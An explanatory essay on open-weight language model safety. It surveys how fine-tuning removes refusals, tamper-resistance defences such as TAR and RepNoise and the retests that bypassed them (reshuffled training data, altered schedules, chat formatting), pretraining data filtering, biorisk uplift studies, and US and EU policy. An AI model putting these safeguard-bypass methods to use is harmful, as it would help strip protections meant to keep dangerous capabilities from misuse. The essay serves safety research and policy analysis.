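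Dombrowski and colleagues also found that fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in the larger models. This drop went largely unnoticed in the 2023 papers, and it did not appear in multiple-choice accuracy. Editing the weights instead hardly affected quality.

In 2025 researchers knew of no published tests by Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek on models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had assessed whether Llama could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported a brief test of the unaltered Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. In early 2026 Hossain and colleagues wrote that developers and researchers still often evaluate only the original model. Testing models with their safeguards removed, as recommended in 2023, is now an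 established method and has been part of a release decision at OpenAI, but it is not yet general practice.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

If testing shows that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer needs a way to make it safer. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training a model to be hard to adapt to harmful tasks but still easy to adapt to useful ones. The early experiments used small language models of a kind that predates chatbots. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to Llama 3 8B with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance).

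TAR begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer makes a temporary copy, attacks it with a short fine-tuning run, and measures how well the attack worked. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. In simplified form, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

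Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the attacked copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over different attacks. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is small when an attack fails, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is small when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these terms. TAR computes the correction on the attacked copy and applies it to the original, because calculating exactly how each original weight affects the copy at the end of an attack would take a great deal of computation.

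Earlier work had defined resistance as a high loss for the attacker. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when a model was trained this way, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the model so that the attacked copy would spread its probability over many possible tokens. This eventually impeded the attacker for the whole simulated run.

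They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table gives average percentage scores on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25, and on the parts of MMLU unrelated to each subject. RMU is an earlier method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | MMLU, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
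| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR was far more durable than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points. It did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was weaker at preventing knowledge recovery under LoRA and some unfamiliar training settings.

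### Retests with small changes

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful material into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

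The retest of RepNoise first used the same model, code and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. With five random orders, the most harmful run at two of the settings was almost as harmful as a run on an undefended Llama 2-Chat.

TAR had the same problem. The group repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks on the biology version, five times each. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45 percent. In the group's tests, the best run of each attack passed 60 percent, close to the undefended model's accuracy. An average over several runs hides this result, which matters because an attacker can keep the best run.

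Switching to widely used training software made the attacks on both defences more reliable. A small change to the training schedule also made the attacks on TAR more reliable. TAR had worked partly by making the first updates so large that they damaged the model, and the changed schedule bypassed the defence by avoiding this damage. Even fine-tuning on harmless biology text recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

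The researchers bypassed the protection in an early version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. When they put the test questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, accuracy rose from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent. TAR's developers fixed this in a second version, but that model often gave garbled replies to questions as basic as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 percent on school mathematics, compared with 74.4 percent for the original Llama 3. Most of this damage did not show up on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where its score fell by only about 11 points.

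The second version also gave harmful answers 18.8 percent of the time on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study with ten examples, up from 4.3 percent for the original. Training the model to lose one kind of knowledge apparently weakened its ordinary refusals.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A revised version, which cites their retests, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers of defences follow the makers of burglary safes, who specify which tools a safe resists and for how long. A defence with a modest rating could still be useful, for instance against the accidental loss of refusals. No defence has yet proved reliable against a determined attacker, and this includes those in the five hardened models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

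### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and RepNoise start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, which is a reason to keep it out of the pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch with that material left out.

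Their filter first searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and kept those with fewer than two such terms. The strict version deleted the rest, about 8.4 percent of the pre-training documents. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a small language model to find and keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

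The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous biology questions. They resisted fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

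A filtered model has no answer to give, so the attacker has to teach it the subject and not just change how it responds.

The financial barrier is lower than it sounds. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or roughly $120 at the rate paid in the Kimi K2.5 work. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200, the same as the budget for removing Llama 2-Chat's refusals in 2023. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain, since WMDP's questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make. The experiment does not show how much more fine-tuning the attacks would have needed to succeed.

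Researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### What filtering cannot cover

Filtering training data does little to preserve refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. A model may also need examples of harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Meta made a similar argument for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's training data. The explanation is still a hypothesis,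 but it fits both sets of results.

Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data does little to hinder someone who wants insults, scam messages or propaganda. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Users can also put the information a filtered model lacks into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on the dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. They point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much, though this is less reassuring when the passage is difficult to understand.

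According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filters that delete whole documents from training data also remove useful material, because unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities.

Mild filtering of training data may have no measurable effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The comparison is weak evidence about complete removal, because a model that sees half the documents on a subject can still learn most of what the full set contains.

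### Suppression during pre-training

In the most promising result of 2026, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by alternating ordinary pre-training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, a model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained only on filtered text. Larger models had a better trade-off between suppressing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge.

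This gain cannot simply be multiplied by the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects, measures and model sizes. A model with one billion weights is also very small for 2026. There is some reason to expect filtering itself to keep working at larger sizes, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that it removes more ability from larger models. However, that evidence only covers models up to 1.8 billion weights.

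Developers of biological models already filter their training data seriously. Those who built Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Filtering for general language models is harder to judge because the companies that had publicly disclosed it by 2025 gave few details about what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is specific about removing pornography and personal data but leaves filters for particular harms to future training.

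## The argument over publishing weights

No safeguard built into a model's weights has yet survived a determined attempt to remove it, so the only dependable way to protect a dangerous model is to keep its weights private. The Palisade researchers concluded from their own results that developers should think harder before publishing. Their argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply.
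2. Somebody will.
3. Future models will be able to help people do grave harm.
4. A developer cannot take back published weights.
5. Developers should therefore assess what the altered model could do before deciding whether to publish.

Lermen and colleagues accept that public weights make some kinds of research possible and that the models of the time posed a limited risk. When they first announced the 70B result in October 2023, they went further, urging Meta to reconsider publishing its powerful models and predicting that future releases would do more harm than good. That claim needs much more evidence than the call for testing, because testing before release is worthwhile if grave harm is merely possible, whereas a case against release has to show that the harm would outweigh the benefits.

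### Cheap, likely and irreversible

Hardly anyone disputes that refusals are cheap to remove. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) describes researchers doing it to Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, which are newer than the models of 2023. The usual reply is that customers can fine-tune closed models too, as Henderson and colleagues argued when policymakers were considering export controls on open models. This is a good objection to a rule that covers only open models, but published weights are no safer because closed models can also be fine-tuned.

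The prediction that somebody would remove the refusals has also come true. The law firm Akerman describes one removal tool whose creator credits it with more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads. The creator's figure for the number of models is plausible given the independent counts.

People disagree about how much it matters that publishing weights is irreversible. In remarks prepared for a Senate forum, Zuckerberg (2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*) said that Meta worked with cloud providers to add filters to the systems that "most people will actually use". He is probably right about most people, but someone planning a crime can avoid the filters and ignore the usage rules. When Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models, Meta replied that its policy forbade this. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* called the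 reply meaningless because Meta cannot enforce the policy on people who already have the weights.

Zuckerberg also compared open models to open-source software, which is generally more secure because many people can find faults and share the fixes. The comparison fits only partly. Outside researchers did find the faults in Llama 2-Chat's refusals, but people install software fixes to protect themselves, and someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to install a fix that restores them.

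Another reply is that the base models were already public. This is a strong objection to treating refusal removal as a new danger, but a weaker one to the advice about publishing, because a base model's weights can't be recalled either. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2024, *30 - AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*) that safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place. If he is right, a developer who publishes only the base model takes much the same risk.

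### Marginal risk

The step about grave harm is the most contested. A model that gives dangerous instructions adds little danger if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask for the marginal risk of a release compared with existing technology in general, and not just with other open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six parts of their analysis:

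- specify the threat
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- examine the existing defences
- give evidence of the marginal risk
- judge how hard it would be to defend against
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

The Palisade papers contribute mainly to the fifth part, since they show that trained refusals are not a defence once the weights are public. They name threats such as phishing, harassment and weapons, but do not measure how much of this harm people could already do without the model. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps across the field and concluded that existing research was not enough to determine how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also think much of the disagreement arises because studies cover different parts of the analysis and make different assumptions.

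Ladish accepts this test. He told Filan that it makes no important difference whether a person finds something on Google in five seconds or gets it from Llama in two. He also said that the altered Llama 2 would answer anything but was "just not that smart", so it didn't help much with many tasks. He objects that Kapoor and colleagues leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He worries that published weights could help somebody build such a system, and he calls this the most important part of the question. This worry is very hard to test, because no experiment on Llama 2 could show what would follow from publishing a far more capable model. People who disagree about AGI can therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about releases.

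The essay *Propaganda or Science* proposes two tests for claims about biological weapons. The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The essay says the main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. It argues that if knowledge is 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a weapon, a model can remove only that 0.1 percent.

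The arithmetic is less reassuring if an attacker has to succeed at every stage, because the chances then multiply:

$$\text{expected attacks} = N \times p_k \times p_o$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $p_k$ is the chance that an attacker gets the necessary knowledge, and $p_o$ is the chance of overcoming all the other obstacles. In an invented case with ten attempts, a $p_k$ of 0.2 and a $p_o$ of 0.001, the expected number of attacks is 0.002. If a model raises $p_k$ to 0.4, that number doubles to 0.004, even though the other obstacles still stop 999 attackers in 1,000. The number is still very small, so the essay may still be right that the added risk is minor, but that depends on how many people one attack could kill and how many more people would try.

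### A hackathon with an altered Llama 2

The best-known attempt to test an altered open-weight model for this kind of harm took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pose as bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains, so they thought it unlikely to spread if released.

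Each participant put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2 70B and could also search the web. One was Meta's chat model, which the paper confusingly calls "Base". The other was an uncensored model from hobbyists, which the researchers had trained further on virology papers for about $20. The extra training made no appreciable difference.

Eleven of the 17 participants asked only openly malicious questions, as instructed. The chat model nearly always refused these, while the altered model nearly always tried to answer. No participant gathered everything needed within the one to three hours available, though one came very close. The researchers could get the altered model to explain the most accessible route in 30 minutes, if the user recognised and ignored its mistakes. A novice would find that difficult, and participants lost considerable time to citations and facts that the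 model had invented.

The study had no group with internet access alone, so it cannot show that participants got further than they would have with a search engine. It does show that the altered model was more willing to help than the original. One of the researchers later agreed in an online discussion that an internet-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the results did not establish that the open models of 2023 made bioterrorism by non-experts much more likely.

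Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that even if the information is available elsewhere, a model saves people from searching through many sources, explains technical material to non-experts, and helps them judge quickly whether a plan is feasible. If a task looks easier, more people may attempt it, which would raise $N$ in the formula above. This is plausible, since people use chatbots for lawful work for the same reasons. But the experiment did not measure whether it happens, and the paper's main conclusion, which is about future models with far fewer errors, depends more on a forecast of progress than on what the 17 participants did.

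### Trials with an internet-only group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, did include the missing comparison. RAND assigned each of 12 teams of three researchers one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two had the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Three more teams with different backgrounds also used the models.

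Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. The study combined the biological score $b$ and the operational score $o$ into a viability score:

$$v = \sqrt{b \times o}$$

The viability score penalises a plan that fails on one side, so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5. Plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more viable than the others. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly matched information readily available on the internet.

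The study had only four internet-only teams, too few to rule out a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues think differences in the members' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. The researchers added a team of experienced chatbot users after other teams struggled to get useful help, and it produced the highest-scoring plan, but one team is weak evidence. The teams also received advice on getting around refusals rather than a model with its refusals removed. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating this study and a similar one as conclusive.

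Neither study compared an altered model with internet access alone, because Gopal and colleagues had no internet-only group and Mouton and colleagues had no altered model.

Models have improved much since then, and opinions within RAND have shifted too. In a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Useful answers do not guarantee success, however. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

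This trial is the best evidence so far on novices, because it measures what people managed to do rather than what they wrote in a plan. It supports the view that practical skill is a large obstacle. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect, and the models were more than a year old by late 2026. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may need only the missing knowledge. The news site Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the related point that the danger depends on whom the tools help most.

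Biology has received most of the attention because a single attack could kill many people, but it may not be where altered models do the most harm. Based on their work with BadLlama, Gade and colleagues expected the most harmful uses of Llama 2 to be deception, harassment, persuasion and disinformation. Ladish thinks computer crime is easier to predict than bioterrorism. Very few people want to start a pandemic, but criminals already make a living from ransomware and will use AI wherever it helps. For these harms, the added risk of a release depends heavily on whether criminals could get the same help from a hosted model by disguising what they want.

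### What open weights are good for

Even if publishing weights carries a real marginal risk, the benefits also bear on whether a developer should publish. Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of open models, with some caveats, including innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. Zuckerberg made similar arguments. He also said that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi and that he preferred American companies to set the standard. New America's *Responsible Use* quotes a joint statement in which people in the field say that openness and broad access are needed to reduce the harms of AI.

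Research on refusals is a good example of the benefit of publishing weights, because neither Wei and colleagues nor Arditi and colleagues could have done their work without them. Hobbyists later borrowed from this research, so it also contributed to the harm.

*Propaganda or Science* calls for explicitly weighing the benefits of open models against their harms. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and the essay argues that even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open models hastened a cure for several cancers. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the example leaves out pandemics, which worry Gopal and colleagues most. They argue that some technologies are too destructive to distribute freely, and they point out that societies do not share nuclear reactors, although open experimentation might improve them. In 2023 they thought that AI models had arguably not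 yet reached that level of destructiveness.

The two sides are closer in principle than they sound. Zuckerberg told the Senate forum that people at Meta were not "zealots" about openness and that the company would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence. Lermen and colleagues asked for an assessment before each release, not a permanent ban. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable a model must be before publishing its weights is too dangerous, and about who should decide.

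### The exchange in the Senate

The forum on 13 September 2023 was mostly closed to the press. More than two thirds of the senators attended, according to their majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that his team had removed Llama 2's safety controls with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. This account comes from a *Washington Post* report, reprinted by the Press Herald, that relied on two people who spoke anonymously. Meta declined to comment.

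The reported exchange is well supported, but nobody outside the room can check the exact words. Two senators later recalled Zuckerberg naming YouTube as a source. Accounts of the reaction differ. One senator remembered it as a rare moment that caught people's attention, while Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* says the audience laughed at Harris.

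Harris's claim about cost was believable, since $800 is well above what the Palisade researchers later reported. The claim about the weapon was more doubtful, because a model can write convincing instructions that do not work. That summer Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had told the Senate that the systems he and his collaborators studied could fill in some of the difficult steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably", and Llama 2 is unlikely to have done better.

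The exchange happened about three weeks before the first of the four papers appeared, so the Senate did not learn about refusal removal from them. Harris's demonstration shows that people in Washington had already heard a dramatic account of it, with little detail.

### American policy

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. According to Mouton and colleagues, it required companies deploying the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government. The order's definition of a powerful "dual-use" model covered models even if their developers had added safeguards against dangerous uses, such as refusals. The order also named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of publishing weights, alongside the benefits to innovation, and ordered a consultation on what to do.

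This wording closely matches the Palisade argument, but the order had been in preparation for months and came out within days of the two Palisade papers. Its drafters could have known of the two papers from early October, of Harris's demonstration, or of none of them. The order cites no research, so the timing cannot show that any of the four papers influenced it.

The consultation led to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risks and benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. This recommendation was closer to the Palisade researchers' call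 for assessment than to their wish for fewer releases.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. In June 2026 another order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. In October, an analysis in *Lawfare* described the result as a licensing system in practice.

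That kind of intervention works only on a model that the company still controls. Anthropic could withdraw its models and later restore them, but a developer that had published weights could only stop offering the download. The government's one real chance to act on an open-weight model is before its release. In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not easily tell how it would treat open-weight models.

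### European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its documentation duties, but not if they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, developers of these models should use safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, and should take account of how they plan to release the model. Regulators had clearly accepted by then that refusals can be trained away, but dozens of studies had shown this by 2025, so the wording cannot be credited to any one of them.

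Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine can affect only a developer's future releases.

The law is harder to apply to the person who removes the refusals. The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Gopal and colleagues put the training of Llama 2 70B at 1,720,320 GPU hours, a third of which is 573,440. Palisade's $200 budget for the same model would have bought about 133 hours. By this measure, someone who removes a model's refusals takes on none of a provider's duties, although criminal law still applies to what people do with the result.

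Gopal and colleagues foresaw a similar gap in 2023. They expected the person who altered a model to be liable for a catastrophe, but thought that person's identity might be unknown. They proposed making developers who published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, liable for damage above a set threshold, whoever caused it. Developers would have to carry insurance, much as nuclear plant operators do, with premiums that rose with the model's biological abilities. The proposal would give developers a financial reason to test altered models. But a small developer that gives its model away has no income to pay the premium, so the requirement could amount to a ban.

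### Developers' own rules

There are no firm rules on publishing weights, so the decision is largely up to the developer. Meta said in a framework published in February 2025 that it would not release a model it judged high risk until it had reduced the risk, and that it would stop developing a model it judged critical risk. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, a more cautious position than he took in 2023 about the models of that time. But that same month Meta declined to sign the European code of practice, citing legal uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, and the AI Act applies to Meta either way.

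OpenAI tested deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss, as Lermen and colleagues had recommended, but it may not have done so because of their advice, since the risk was widely known by 2025. Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, curbing the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne. Removing the model's refusals will not restore that ability if it is absent from the weights, but if Moonshot only trained the model to hold back, cheap fine-tuning may undo that training.
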